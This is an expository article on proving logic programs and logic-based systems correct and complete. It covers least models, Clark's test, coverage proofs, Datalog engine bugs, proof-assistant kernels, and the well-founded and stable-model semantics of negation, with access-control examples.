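# Provable correctness of logic-based systems for trusted and safe use

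## Logic-based systems and what can be proved about them

A logic-based system is software that draws conclusions from explicit facts and rules by fixed steps of inference. Some decide who may open a medical record, while others search program code for faults or check mathematical proofs. Proving such a system correct means showing mathematically that its answers agree with a specification, which states precisely which answers the system must give, may give and must not give. A proof covers every input within its theorem, not just the inputs a tester thought of. However, it applies only to the object its theorem is about, and a running system contains several objects that a theorem could be about.

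### Facts, rules and the least model

Take a small program that decides who may read a document:

```
owner(ana).
shares(ana, ben).
may_read(X) :- owner(X).
may_read(Y) :- may_read(X), shares(X, Y).
```

The top two lines are facts: Ana owns the document, and she has shared it with Ben. The other two are rules. The symbol ":-" means "if", a comma means "and", and capital letters are variables that stand for anyone. So an owner may read the document, and so may anyone a reader shares it with. The part of a rule before ":-" is its head, and the part after it is its body. A query is a question to the system, such as may_read(ben)?

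*Minimal models and fixpoint semantics for definite logic programs* (Sergot, 2005) defines the meaning of these lines using interpretations, without reference to any machine. For a program like this one, an interpretation is a list of the statements that count as true, and all others are false. Logicians call this simple kind a Herbrand interpretation. Two people and three predicates allow eight statements: two about ownership, four about sharing and two about reading. That makes 2⁸ = 256 interpretations. A model is an interpretation in which every fact and rule of the program holds. The two facts alone are not a model, because the owner rule also requires may_read(ana). Sixteen of the interpretations are models. They all contain the two facts plus may_read(ana) and may_read(ben), and differ only in extras, such as whether Ben is also an owner. A logical consequence is a statement that is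 true in every model, so the program has exactly four consequences of this simple form.

Nobody wants to list models for a larger program, and there is a direct calculation. Let T be the operation that takes a set of statements and returns the head of every rule instance whose body lies in that set. Facts count as rules with an empty body. Starting from nothing:

```
T(∅)  = { owner(ana), shares(ana, ben) }
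T²(∅) = { owner(ana), shares(ana, ben), may_read(ana) }
T³(∅) = { owner(ana), shares(ana, ben), may_read(ana), may_read(ben) }
T⁴(∅) = T³(∅)
```

The calculation settles at the least model, the smallest set of facts closed under the rules. A theorem by Maarten van Emden and Robert Kowalski, which Sergot presents, shows that the calculation always produces the facts that all models have in common. The theorem holds only for rules without negation. For example, the rules "p if not q" and "q if not p" have two minimal models and no least model.

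A derivation records the steps that lead to a single conclusion. Here may_read(ben) rests on may_read(ana) and shares(ana, ben), and may_read(ana) rests on owner(ana). A derivation drawn with the conclusion at the root and the facts at the leaves is called a proof tree. Tantow, Gerlach and colleagues, in *Verifying Datalog Reasoning with Lean*, prove that the facts with a proof tree are exactly the facts of the least model. If every statement in the body of a rule has a tree, joining those trees under a new root gives a tree for the head, so the facts with trees form a model. Conversely, an induction on the height of a tree shows that its root belongs to every model. For rules of this kind, then, a fact has a derivation exactly when it is true in all models.

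### The main kinds of system

The calculation with T works forwards from the facts and is called forward chaining. Backward chaining starts from a query and looks for rules whose heads match it. For the query may_read(ben), the owner rule leads to the goal owner(ben), which fails. The sharing rule leads to two goals, that some X may read the document and that X shared it with Ben, and Ana satisfies both. *A Shallow Embedding of Datalog in Lean* (Shahin, 2026) gives an example in which the fact R(0) and the rule "R(x + 1) if R(x)" put every natural number into R, so forward chaining never finishes, but backward chaining can still prove R(77). In the document program, by contrast, forward chaining stops after a few rounds, but a plain depth-first backward search for may_read(carl) runs forever because the sharing rule keeps calling itself.

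Prolog, whose first version dates from 1972, is a full programming language that answers queries by backward chaining and depth-first search over terms nested to any depth. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (Körner, Leuschel and colleagues, 2022) puts these features at the core of its proposed definition of the language. Datalog allows only constants and variables as terms, so a finite database yields finitely many facts and forward chaining stops in time polynomial in the number of input facts. Answer set programs make heavy use of negation, and each answer is a whole set of facts, such as a workable timetable. SAT solvers decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a propositional formula, and SMT solvers extend this to arithmetic and other theories. Policy engines apply rules about who may do what and return "permit" or "deny" for each request. Proof assistants check proofs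 that people or other programs have written.

### Four objects of proof

When people call a logic-based system "proved correct", the proof may concern its inference rules, its program, its engine or a single answer.

Inference rules are sound if everything they derive follows from the premises, and complete if they can derive everything that follows. SLD-resolution, the form of backward chaining behind Prolog, has both properties for programs without negation. As Drabent (2014) puts it, an instance of a query is an answer exactly when it follows logically from the program. Because this result holds for all such programs, it is not evidence that any particular program is correct.

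Suppose the programmer had left a condition out of the sharing rule:

```
may_read(Y) :- shares(X, Y).
```

This version has the same least model as the original on the two facts about Ana and Ben, so a test on those facts would pass. If we add shares(carl, dora), where Carl has no access to the document himself, the faulty program yields may_read(dora). Every inference step is sound, so the fault appears only when someone compares the program with a specification. Here the specification is that a person may read the document if a chain of shares leads from an owner to that person. Let M be the least model and S the set of answers in the specification. *On systematic construction of correct logic programs* (Drabent, 2025) defines a program as correct when M ⊆ S and complete when S ⊆ M. The faulty program is incorrect because may_read(dora) is in M but not in S. With the rule "may_read(Y)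 :- owner(X), shares(X, Y)", the program is correct but incomplete, because it gives Eve no permission even when Ben passes the document on to her.

A proof about a program assumes that the engine, the software that runs the program, does what the theory prescribes. *Finding Cross-rule Optimization Bugs in Datalog Engines* (Zhang, Wang and Rigger, 2024) describes a correct program that gave a wrong result because the engine was faulty. The program finds all nodes of a graph from which one can take two steps. On a graph with arrows from 0 to 1 and from 1 to itself, it should return 0 and 1, but the Datalog engine CozoDB returned only 1. The error was in CozoDB's implementation of semi-naive evaluation, an optimisation that keeps forward chaining from deriving old facts again in each round, so studying the program's rules could not have revealed it.

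Zhang and colleagues found other cases by comparing normal runs with runs in which the engine was given one rule at a time and so could not optimise across rules. The comparison revealed 30 bugs in four mature engines, and 13 of these bugs produced wrong results without any warning. They also counted 39 such logic bugs among 222 reports in the bug tracker of Soufflé, another of the four engines, and 21 of those were due to faulty optimisations. The 13 bugs were found with machine-generated programs, so they do not show how often the engines fail in ordinary use. Bugs are still being found, and *E Graph Based Metamorphic Testing for Datalog Engines* (2026) describes a previously unreported one in the engine FlowLog.

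Prolog engines deliberately depart from the theory of unification, the step that matches a query with the head of a rule. Unification should not match a variable with a larger term that contains the same variable, but Prolog normally skips the test for this, called the occur-check, to save time. Given the single fact next(N, s(N)), meaning that s(N) comes after N, a typical Prolog system answers yes to the query next(X, X)?, which wrongly implies that some number comes after itself. *A note on occur-check (extended report)* (Drabent, 2022) says that skipping the check is usually harmless, but that programmers' confidence in doing so often lacks theoretical justification. *Logic + control* (2011) provides that justification for one program by proving that skipping the check cannot affect the results of the program's intended queries.

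The remaining object to verify is a single answer. Some engines can output a certificate with an answer, such as a proof tree, which a separate program can use to confirm the answer. To check the tree for may_read(ben), the program only has to confirm that the leaves are in the database and that each step is an instance of a rule. If the check passes, the user knows that the answer follows from the rules, even if the engine has bugs. The check does not show that the rules are right, since may_read(dora) has a valid proof tree under the faulty program. A tree for one answer is also no evidence about other answers. CozoDB's answer 1 was correct and has a valid tree, but the engine failed to return 0.

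### Wrong permissions and missed alarms

Whether an extra answer or a missing answer does more harm depends on the program. In the document program, an extra answer is a wrong permission, which correctness excludes. A missing answer is less serious because it only keeps out someone with a right to read, who will probably complain. In a program whose rules derive alarm(Z) for each dangerous valve or transaction, a missing answer is worse because it leaves a danger unreported, while an extra answer only raises a false alarm. Only completeness excludes missing answers.

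Correctness and completeness are each of little use alone, since a program that never answers is correct and one that permits everything to everyone is complete. Which property matters more for safety also depends on how a system's designers use the answers. If they let everyone in except those for whom the program derives deny(Z), the program must be complete to keep Dora out. It is therefore a little worrying that research has focused much more on correctness. Drabent notes that Krzysztof Apt's important 1997 monograph on logic programming does not mention the completeness of programs.

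Many tools that search code for faults run on Datalog engines, so if an engine wrongly omits a fact, the tool may miss a fault. *Dependency Aware Metamorphic Testing of Datalog Engines* (2023) rates such bugs as severe for this reason and says they could have catastrophic consequences in safety-critical settings.

### Three meanings of completeness

"Complete" has so far described both inference rules and programs, and logicians also apply it to theories. The three meanings are independent enough to cause confusion.

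The classic result about inference rules is Kurt Gödel's. In a 1928 textbook, David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked whether a certain set of axioms and rules for first-order logic, the logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some", is enough to derive every formula that is true under all interpretations. In his 1929 doctoral thesis, published in revised form in 1930, Gödel proved that it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel* (2007) outlines the proof.

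A program is complete or incomplete relative to a specification, and Gödel's theorem does not concern this kind of completeness. The program that omits Eve is incomplete even though SLD-resolution can derive all of its consequences.

A theory is a set of axioms together with everything that can be derived from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* defines a theory as complete if, for every statement in its language, it proves either the statement or its negation. The four-line document program is incomplete as a theory. Some of its sixteen models contain owner(ben) and others do not, so neither that statement nor its negation follows. Hardly anyone would call this a defect. A system that answers "no" to owner(ben)? also assumes that whatever it cannot derive is false. Completeness is not always a merit, since an inconsistent theory proves everything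 and is therefore trivially complete. Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931 concern the completeness of theories, so they do not conflict with his earlier result. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, all logically valid formulas are provable, but the systems Gödel examined can neither prove nor refute some sentences of arithmetic.

### Proof assistants and kernels

People make mistakes in proofs about programs and engines just as they do in the programs. A proof assistant is software that lets people write definitions and proofs and checks every step. Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle are the best known. Shahin contrasts them with Datalog, where inference is automatic. Users of a proof assistant have to supply a proof for each new statement, by hand or with the help of other software, but they get a much richer language. They can define what a model is, or what an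 engine does, and prove theorems about all programs at once. Tantow and colleagues did this in Lean for their theorem on proof trees.

In Lean, a theorem is a type, in the programming sense, and a proof is an expression of that type. A proof of may_read(ben) is the proof tree written on one line. It is in effect the sharing rule applied to two things: the owner rule applied to Ana's ownership, and the fact that Ana shared the document with Ben. For longer proofs, people use tactics, which are programs that search for the expression. A tactic can be as large and as buggy as any other software, but this is tolerable because the kernel, a small part of the proof assistant, checks the finished expression and accepts or rejects it. If a tactic produces nonsense, the kernel rejects the result and the user has lost some time. A false theorem is accepted only if the kernel itself is faulty, which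 has happened, or if the user has assumed a false axiom.

The trusted base of a proof is everything that must work as assumed for its conclusion to hold of the real system, and it can be larger than the kernel. Long calculations run slowly inside a kernel, so Lean also lets users run them as compiled code and accept the result. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) checks about 170 megabytes of generated data this way, in 472 theorems. The kernel has checked a proof that the checking functions are correct, but anyone relying on the result must also trust the Lean compiler. *count-catcher* (2026), a tool that turns certificates from model counters (programs that count the satisfying assignments of a formula) into Lean theorems, has a similar gap because its checker runs as a precompiled library. The definitions given to the kernel and the C code that runs are built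 together from the same source, but Lean does not check that they agree when it loads the library.

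## Correct and complete programs

A program that is both correct (M ⊆ S) and complete (S ⊆ M) has M = S, so its specification describes its answers exactly. An exact match is a poor goal for most programs. None of the programs below use negation, which needs a more complicated theory.

### Why exact specifications get in the way

Joining two lists is a standard exercise in Prolog. Prolog writes the empty list as [], and [H|K] stands for a list with first element H and remaining elements K. The usual program has one fact and one rule:

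```
app([], L, L).
app([H|K], L, [H|N]) :- app(K, L, N).
```

The third argument of app should be the first two joined. For example, app([], [c], [c]) is an instance of the fact, and applying the rule twice gives app([a,b], [c], [a,b,c]).

Let S contain app(k, l, n) whenever k, l and n are lists and n consists of k followed by l. The program is complete for S but not correct, because its first line doesn't require L to be a list. It therefore also accepts app([], a, a), where a is a constant. One way to get M = S is to add a check that L is a list, but the check has to traverse the whole second list, which the original program never inspects, and Drabent considers the result too inefficient for practical use. The alternative is to keep the program and extend S until it matches M. This requires settling questions like "should append([],7,7) be correct?", which *Proving Correctness and Completeness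 of Normal Programs* (Drabent and Miłkowska, 2005) gives as an example of a needless complication. People who join lists supply two lists, and people who split a list supply the third argument, so neither group sees the odd answers.

Programmers also get exact descriptions wrong. *On completeness of logic programs* (Drabent, 2014) mentions a published program that supposedly defines list inclusion, where every element of one list occurs in another. One of its lines is included([], L), so it accepts the empty list together with any term, even one that is not a list. The program was usable despite the false description.

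Drabent and Miłkowska therefore use separate specifications for the two properties. An approximate specification is a pair of sets, S_compl for the facts that the program must give and a larger set S_corr for those it may give. The program meets it when

S_compl ⊆ M ⊆ S_corr.

For list joining, S_compl is the set S above, and S_corr adds every app(k, l, n) in which neither l nor n is a list. The program's behaviour does not matter for facts that are in S_corr but not in S_compl, such as app([], a, a). Drabent proves that if no instance of a query is such a fact, the program gives the same answers as a program whose least model is exactly S_compl. For app, this applies to every query whose second or third argument is a list.

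The condition about queries deserves more attention in access control than in list processing. A programmer who calls app will normally pass it lists, but someone trying to open a forbidden document will send any request the system accepts. If S_corr only restricts what registered users may read, a program can satisfy it and still grant access to an unregistered name. When a program controls access, the gap between what the specification requires and what it allows should contain only harmless permissions.

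Some programs have a gap that no reasonable rewriting would remove. *On correctness and completeness of an n queens program* (Drabent, 2021) examines a short program by Thom Frühwirth that places n queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. Its answers can contain variables for empty columns. Such an answer is true for every way of filling in the variables, including ways that put the same queen in two columns, so M contains illegal boards. Drabent's S_corr therefore restricts only facts whose list of columns has no repeated entry. A full solution puts n different queens in n columns, so the restriction applies to it and correctness guarantees a legal board.

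### Clark's test for correctness

One can prove M ⊆ S_corr without computing M by checking each rule separately. In every instance of the rule, if all the facts in the body are in S_corr, the head must be in S_corr too. Drabent credits this test to Keith Clark's 1979 work. In *Predicate Logic as a Computational Formalism*, Clark treats program verification as proving theorems from a logical theory that extends the program.

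Clark's test amounts to T(S_corr) ⊆ S_corr, where T is the one-step operation. The test works because repeatedly applying T, starting from the empty set, builds M. The empty set is a subset of S_corr, and applying T to any subset of S_corr gives another such subset, so M is also a subset of S_corr.

To prove the list program correct, we check its fact and its rule. The fact app([], l, l) is right if l is a list, since putting nothing in front of l leaves l. If l is not a list, the fact is in the gap. For the rule, suppose that app(k, l, n) is allowed. The head is then app([h|k], l, [h|n]). If l or [h|n] is a list, then l or n is a list, so by assumption n is k followed by l, and therefore [h|n] is [h|k] followed by l. If neither l nor [h|n] is a list, the head is in the gap. The program is therefore correct for lists of every length.

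When a rule fails the test, the failing instance shows where to look for the mistake. Drabent takes an example from Ehud Shapiro, a faulty sorting program that turns [2,1,3] into [2,3,1]. It inserts numbers one at a time into a sorted list, using this rule among others:

```
insert(X, [Y|Ys], [Y|Zs]) :- Y > X, insert(X, Ys, Zs).
```

With X = 1, Y = 3 and Ys = [], everything in the body is correct, because 3 is greater than 1 and inserting 1 into the empty list gives [1]. But the head becomes the false claim that inserting 1 into [3] gives [3,1]. Swapping X and Y in the comparison repairs the rule. Other repairs are possible, so the test shows which rule is faulty, but not which part of it. Anyone who tries to prove the program correct will come across this instance, even if no run has ever gone wrong. Drabent found an error this way in an early version of one of his own examples.

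The approximate specification also helps in finding such errors. In Shapiro's method, the programmer judges which intermediate results are right. For the sorting program, one question is whether inserting 2 into [3,1] should give [2,3,1]. The programmer never decided what should happen in this case, because [3,1] is not sorted. The question has no good answer under a single exact specification, but an approximate one allows the result, so the search for the error can continue.

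Clark's test is less well known than one would expect for such a simple method. Krzysztof Apt's monograph and several other works use a different method, which describes the queries a program may receive and the answers it may return, and then follows Prolog's left-to-right order of execution. Reordering the conditions in a rule can therefore make a proof fail, even though the rule's logical meaning stays the same. Drabent and Miłkowska show that Clark's test can prove every property of answers that this method can. The order-dependent method does prove more about the goals that arise during a run, which matters to someone studying the engine's behaviour.

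### Coverage and semi-completeness

The test for missing answers runs the other way, from the head of a rule to its body. A fact is covered if it is the head of some rule instance whose body contains only facts in S_compl. Facts written directly in the program have an empty body, so they are always covered. Drabent proves that if every fact in S_compl is covered, the program is semi-complete, meaning it gives all the required answers to any query on which it stops. In terms of T, the test is S_compl ⊆ T(S_compl).

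To see why, suppose a user asks for a required fact. Since the fact is covered, backward chaining can replace it with goals that are also required. These goals are covered too, so the search can replace each of them in the same way, and no goal fails along this line of search. The line therefore either runs out of goals, which means success, or goes on forever. If the whole search stops, this line must have run out of goals, so the search has found the answer.

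The inclusion S_compl ⊆ T(S_compl) does not guarantee completeness, because it also holds for facts that support one another in a circle, whereas M contains only facts that T can derive starting from the empty set. For example, if a program has only the rule "p :- p" and p is required, then p is covered because the rule derives p from p. Yet M is empty, and a search for p never stops.

We can rule out circles by giving each fact a natural number such that, in every instance of every rule, the head has a larger number than each fact in the body. The numbers then decrease along any chain of goals, so the chain must end. For app, the number can be the length of the first list, since each use of the rule shortens it by one. The program also passes the coverage test. A required fact with an empty first list is an instance of the program's first line, and any other required fact follows by the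 rule from the one with the first element removed. The program is therefore semi-complete, and with the numbering it is complete.

Many useful programs have no such numbering because it must work for every instance of every rule, including instances that no successful derivation uses. Pierre Deransart and Jan Małuszyński published a more flexible condition in 1993. It requires numbers only for the facts in S_compl, and each of these facts needs only one covering instance whose body facts have smaller numbers. Completeness follows by induction, since a rule derives each required fact from required facts with smaller numbers, which are already in M. The condition can be used to prove completeness even for programs on which backward chaining may run forever. *Logic + control* recommends proving semi-completeness and termination separately in most cases, since a programmer has to establish termination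 anyway.

### Building a list-membership program

Programmers can also use the tests as a guide when writing programs. In his 2025 paper, Drabent constructs rules until they cover every required fact, and accepts a rule only if it passes Clark's test. His formal method leaves out termination, which the programmer can ensure by any means.

His opening example is a program for m(e, u), which should hold when e is an element of the list u. The required facts are those in which u is a list and e is one of its elements. The allowed facts also include every m(e, u) in which u is not a list. A required fact can take two forms. If e is the first element, this line covers it:

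```
m(E, [E|_]).
```

The underscore stands for a variable whose value does not matter. The line passes Clark's test because the first element of a list is certainly an element of it. If e occurs later, then it is an element of the rest of the list, which suggests a rule:

```
m(E, [_|T]) :- m(E, T).
```

The fact m(a, [b,a]) is covered because the rule derives it from m(a, [a]), which is itself required. The rule also passes Clark's test, since an element of T is an element of any list that ends in T. Each use of the rule shortens the list by one, so the search stops for any given element and list. The program is correct and complete, and is the same as Prolog's built-in member predicate.

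Drabent also shows how the second step could go wrong. A programmer might write the fact

```
m(E, [F|T]).
```

It covers everything that still needs covering, but with E = a, F = b and T = [] it yields m(a, [b]), and a is not an element of [b]. Clark's test rejects it. A stranger mistake is the rule

```
m(E, [F|T]) :- m(E, [F|T]).
```

It passes Clark's test because it derives nothing except what it starts from. It passes the coverage test because each required fact supports itself. But with this rule in place of the right one, M contains only facts in which e comes first, and a search for a in [b,a] calls itself forever. The program is correct and semi-complete, and useless for most lists. (Drabent prints underscores where the rule above has F. Prolog treats two underscores as different variables, and on that reading the rule would fail Clark's test, since it would derive m(a, [b]) from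 m(a, [a]).)

The coverage test needs care with engines that avoid endless searches. Some Prolog systems do this by tabling, which means they store earlier goals and their answers and do not start a new search when a goal recurs. On such a system, the search for a in [b,a] stops and wrongly reports failure. Drabent's method for these systems therefore includes decreasing numbers in the test.

### Six permissions

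Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl use a system that holds two documents, a plan and a budget. There are six possible permissions to read. By the policy, the owner of a document must be able to read it, and so must anyone with whom the owner shares it. The policy leaves open whether people can read a document that reached them through a longer chain of shares. Nobody else may read it. The program is the earlier one with the document added to each statement:

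```
owner(ana, plan).
owner(ana, budget).
shares(ana, ben, plan).
shares(ben, ana, plan).
shares(ben, carl, plan).
may_read(X, D) :- owner(X, D).
may_read(Y, D) :- may_read(X, D), shares(X, Y, D).
```

Ana owns both documents, the plan and the budget. She has shared the plan with Ben, who has sent it back to her and on to Carl. S_compl consists of these five facts about owners and shares and three permissions: Ana's for each document and Ben's for the plan. S_corr also contains Carl's permission for the plan. The other two permissions, Ben's and Carl's for the budget, are forbidden.

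Proving the program correct requires checking five rule instances, because no others have a body inside S_corr. The owner rule applies to the two facts about owners and gives Ana her two permissions. The sharing rule applies to the three shares of the plan and gives Ben, Ana and Carl permission for it. All of these permissions are allowed, so the program passes Clark's test.

In the completeness proof, the owner rule covers Ana's two permissions, and the sharing rule covers Ben's because Ana's permission for the plan and her share with Ben are both in S_compl. The proof must also rule out circular derivations. No numbering works for every instance of the sharing rule, since with X = Y the same permission appears in the head and the body. But the condition of Deransart and Małuszyński is easy to meet. If the facts about owners and shares get 0, Ana's permissions 1 and Ben's permission 2, each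 required permission follows from facts with smaller numbers. The program is therefore complete, although the sharing rule can still send a depth-first search into an endless loop.

Now suppose a programmer adds a rule with a slip in one variable:

```
may_read(Y, D) :- may_read(X, D), shares(X, Y, E).
```

The document shared is now E instead of D, so when Ana shares the plan with Ben, he can also read the budget. Clark's test fails only on the instance that derives may_read(ben, budget) from may_read(ana, budget) and shares(ana, ben, plan). The program also wrongly lets Carl read the budget, but the instance that derives his permission passes the test because it depends on Ben's permission, which is already outside S_corr. The test therefore locates the source of the error. The coverage test still succeeds because adding a rule cannot make a covered atom uncovered.

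If the programmer instead removes the sharing rule, nothing covers Ben's permission for the plan, and the coverage test fails. Clark's test still succeeds because removing a rule cannot create a wrong answer.

Without the owner rule, the program grants no permissions, but the coverage test fails only for Ana's permission to read the budget. Ben's permission to read the plan covers Ana's, since he sent it back to her, and hers covers his. If the plan were the only document, the program would pass both tests while refusing everyone. The numbering requirement fails for this circle, because Ana's number would have to be both larger and smaller than Ben's.

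| Permission | Policy | Full program | Faulty rule added | Sharing rule removed | Owner rule removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, plan | required | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Ana, budget | required | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Ben, plan | required | yes | yes | no | no |
| Carl, plan | allowed | yes | yes | no | no |
| Ben, budget | forbidden | no | yes | no | no |
| Carl, budget | forbidden | no | yes | no | no |

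This argument works for any database, although a proof is not worth the effort for one this small, where anyone can compare the permissions computed by forward chaining with the policy. Let S_corr contain a permission whenever a chain of shares, possibly of length zero, leads from the document's owner to the reader. The owner rule gives permissions for chains of length zero, and the sharing rule extends a chain by one link, so Clark's test succeeds whatever the facts are. The coverage argument also works for any database, since it uses only owners and the people they share with. Together, these arguments show that the two rules will still follow the policy after any future share.

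The proof also divides into parts, which helps with maintenance. Clark's test applies to one rule at a time, so a programmer who adds a rule has to test only that rule. Coverage depends on all the rules for a predicate, so after removing one, the programmer has to check that the others still cover every required fact. The numbering may involve the whole program.

A failed test does not always mean that the program is wrong. If S_corr had allowed every conceivable fact about owners, on the grounds that the policy is only about reading, the owner rule would derive a forbidden permission from the allowed but untrue fact owner(ben, budget). Clark's test would then fail, even though the program itself never derives that permission. Tightening S_corr to allow only the true facts about owners fixes this. Drabent gives a similar example and shows that a correct program always has some tighter specification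 that works, even if it is just M itself. Finding a convenient one can take ingenuity, much like choosing the right hypothesis for an induction. To prove completeness, one may instead have to add facts to S_compl.

### From small programs to useful ones

The largest worked example, in *Logic + control*, is a 22-line Prolog SAT solver by Jacob Howe and Andy King. Drabent starts with a logic program of four rules and constructs two more versions, proving each correct and complete. The versions define different relations, so a method that required each to be equivalent to the last would not apply. They share an approximate specification. For example, the first version accepts some lists containing items that do not represent any part of a formula, and later versions can treat such lists differently because no proper query contains them.

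The final step adds Prolog's instructions for controlling the search. The SAT solver uses if-then-else, which makes Prolog skip parts of the search. Skipping parts of the search, known as pruning, cannot make the program give an answer that does not follow from its rules, but it can lose answers. The effect is easiest to see with another pruning instruction, the cut, written "!", which tells Prolog to discard the alternatives it has not yet tried. Suppose we add a cut to the owner rule in the document program:

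```
may_read(X, D) :- owner(X, D), !.
```

Prolog still answers yes when asked whether Ben may read the plan, but when asked who may read it, Prolog stops after finding Ana and never lists Ben. *Logic + control* uses a separate theorem to prove that the pruning in the SAT solver loses no required answers, because coverage alone does not guarantee this.

In 2017 Drabent knew of no other published proof of this kind for a practical logic program of at least that size. He argues that competent programmers already think along these lines and can use the tests informally. However, his evidence is a collection of small examples, and he listed classroom experiments as future work in the paper that introduced semi-completeness. Checking a program with hundreds of rules by hand would be laborious, which is one reason Mesnard, Marianne and Payet (2026), in *Automated Theorem Proving for Prolog Verification*,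 try to have software find proofs about Prolog programs.

This kind of specification also cannot express some policies. S_compl can require that Ben be able to read the budget, but it cannot require that Ben or Carl be able to read it and leave the choice to the administrator. S_corr cannot allow each of two permissions while forbidding a program to grant both. Security policies often contain such rules, for instance that nobody may both submit a payment and approve it. Drabent acknowledges the limitation and suggests writing specifications as logical formulas instead of sets of facts.

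## Negation and termination

The tests for correct and complete programs assumed that no rule contains the word "not". Many policies do contain it, such as one that lets every user in except those on a blocked list:

```
enter(X) :- user(X), not blocked(X).
user(ana).
user(ben).
blocked(ben).
```

Ana gets in because blocked(ana) cannot be proved from the program. Logic programmers call this negation as failure. Clark (1978) described it in *Negation as Failure* as a rule that lets a system infer "not P" if every possible proof of P fails.

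Now suppose that someone forgets to enter the fact blocked(ben). The program then lets Ben in. Without negation, a missing fact can only remove answers, but here it adds a wrong one. Because the program is incomplete (it doesn't derive that Ben is blocked), it is also incorrect (it derives that he may enter). So to prove that the program gives no wrong permissions, we also have to prove that it finds everyone who should be blocked.

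A designer can avoid this dependence by demanding positive evidence. *Paraconsistent Semantics for Extended Fuzzy Logic Programs via Approximation Fixpoint Theory* (Kettmann, Strass and colleagues, 2026) contrasts negation as failure, which needs only a lack of evidence for a statement, with strong negation, which needs evidence that the statement is false. If the rule required a recorded clearance for each user, a forgotten entry would keep someone out instead of letting someone in. However, somebody would have to record all the clearances.

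### One program with three meanings

There is no dispute about what the short program means. Disputes begin when rules refer back to themselves, as they do once the administrator adds two more:

```
enter(X)   :- user(X), not blocked(X).
blocked(X) :- linked(X, Y), blocked(Y).
blocked(X) :- duplicate(X, Y), not blocked(Y).
```

The second rule blocks any account linked to a blocked one. The third applies to people with two accounts, and blocks one account if the other is not blocked. The fact blocked(ben) is included again. Carl's and Dora's accounts are linked to each other, and Eve has two accounts, eve1 and eve2, each listed as a duplicate of the other. All six accounts belong to users.

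Clark proposed reading the rules for a predicate as its full definition, so that "if" becomes "if and only if". The result is called the program's completion. In the example, an account is blocked if and only if it is Ben's, has a link to a blocked account, or has a duplicate that is not blocked, so Ana is not blocked. With only two truth values, however, the rule "p if not p" becomes the contradiction "p if and only if not p", from which everything follows. *Logic Programming and Negation*, a survey by Krzysztof Apt and Roland Bol, warns of such inconsistent completions. Kenneth Kunen's *Negation in logic programming* (1987) uses a third truth value, undefined, which p can take without affecting anything else. Under Kunen's semantics, the completion implies that Carl is blocked if and only if Dora is, and that eve1 is blocked if and only if eve2 is not. Neither statement determines who is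 blocked, so all four permissions are undefined, and Prolog searches forever on each of them.

The well-founded model treats a statement as false if its only support is circular. *Causal Resolution of Undefined Answers in Datalog with Negation* (2026) gives a short definition. Take any set X of facts and use it to remove negation from the program: discard every rule instance that contains "not A" for some A in X, and delete the negated conditions from the other instances. The result has no negation, so it has a least model, which we call g(X). A larger X leaves fewer rules, so g turns an underestimate of the true facts into an overestimate, and the reverse. The calculation starts with the empty set K₀ and alternates, with Uᵢ = g(Kᵢ) and Kᵢ₊₁ = g(Uᵢ). Leaving out the facts about users, links and duplicates, we get:

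```
      blocked            enter
K0    nobody             nobody
U0    ben, eve1, eve2    everyone
K1    ben                ana, carl, dora
U1    ben, eve1, eve2    everyone except ben
K2    same as K1
```

Whatever is in the final K is true, whatever is outside the final U is false, and the rest is undefined. Carl and Dora may enter, since the only reason to block either is that the other is blocked. Eve's two accounts remain undefined.

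*The Stable Model Semantics for Logic Programming* (Gelfond and Lifschitz, 1988) removes negation in the same way but doesn't alternate. A set M is a stable model if g(M) = M, which means that using M to decide the negated conditions gives back exactly M. The example has two stable models. Both block Ben and admit Ana, Carl and Dora, but one blocks eve1 and the other blocks eve2.

| Account | Completion, three values | Well-founded model | Stable models |
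|---|---|---|---|
| ana | may enter | may enter | may enter in both |
| ben | may not | may not | may not in either |
| carl, dora | undefined | may enter | may enter in both |
| eve1, eve2 | undefined | undefined | one enters in each model |

### Choosing a meaning

Kunen's semantics suits ordinary Prolog, whose answers are sound under it as long as negated queries contain no unbound variables. The well-founded model suits tabled Prolog and data that contain loops, although no program can compute this model in every case.

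Stable models suit search problems, though that was not their original purpose. Gelfond and Lifschitz gave a program a meaning only if it had exactly one stable model. Marek, Niemelä and Truszczyński recount that answer set programming took shape in 1999 around the idea that each model is a solution to a problem. Two models should therefore suit an administrator who wants to see the possible ways of closing one of Eve's accounts.

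Having several models is less welcome in a program about a game. Suppose that a player who cannot move loses. A position is then winning if some move leads to a position that is not winning for the opponent:

```
win(X) :- move(X, Y), not win(Y).
```

Baumgartner, in *The Well-Founded Model*, applies this rule to a game with moves from c to d, from a to b and from b to a. In the well-founded model and both stable models, c wins and d loses. In one stable model a wins and b loses, and in the other the reverse holds. Neither stable model describes the game correctly, because two players who start at a or b can move back and forth forever. The well-founded model leaves a and b undefined, which correctly describes a draw.

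Some errors in the data can also leave a program with no stable models. This happens if a clerk lists Ana's account as a duplicate of itself, because the third rule then makes Ana blocked if she is not blocked. In the well-founded model, only the statements about Ana become undefined. *Not What You Meant* (Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues, 2026) gives a four-rule program with a longer loop of the same kind. Prolog never terminates on this program, and the query is undefined in the well-founded model. Because the program has no stable models, the query is true in none of them but also, trivially, in all of them. If a door opened for everyone whose permission held in all stable models, the clerk's mistake would open it for Ben.

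Some designers forbid loops through negation, as the early database system NAIL! did. Every program then has exactly one stable model, and the well-founded model agrees with it. In the example, this would rule out the third rule. Prolog would still search forever for Carl, whose loop does not involve negation.

A door also has to turn "undefined" into yes or no, and where it does so matters. If the system treats an undefined enter(eve1) as a refusal, the account stays out, but if it treats an undefined blocked(eve1) as false, the first rule lets the account in. When Bao and colleagues tested language models on such programs in plain English, o4-mini made a similar mistake. It correctly identified a loop as undefined, then treated it as false.

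### Specifications that cover failure

"Not blocked(ben)" succeeds when the query blocked(ben) fails, so a specification for a program with negation must also define which queries may fail. Drabent's 2025 paper uses two sets of facts for this, rather than separate sets for facts that must succeed, may succeed, must fail and may fail. The set Snf ("not false") contains the facts that must not fail, and St ("true") contains those that may succeed. Apart from some unusual cases, Snf is a subset of St, and the two sets correspond to S_compl and S_corr for programs without negation.

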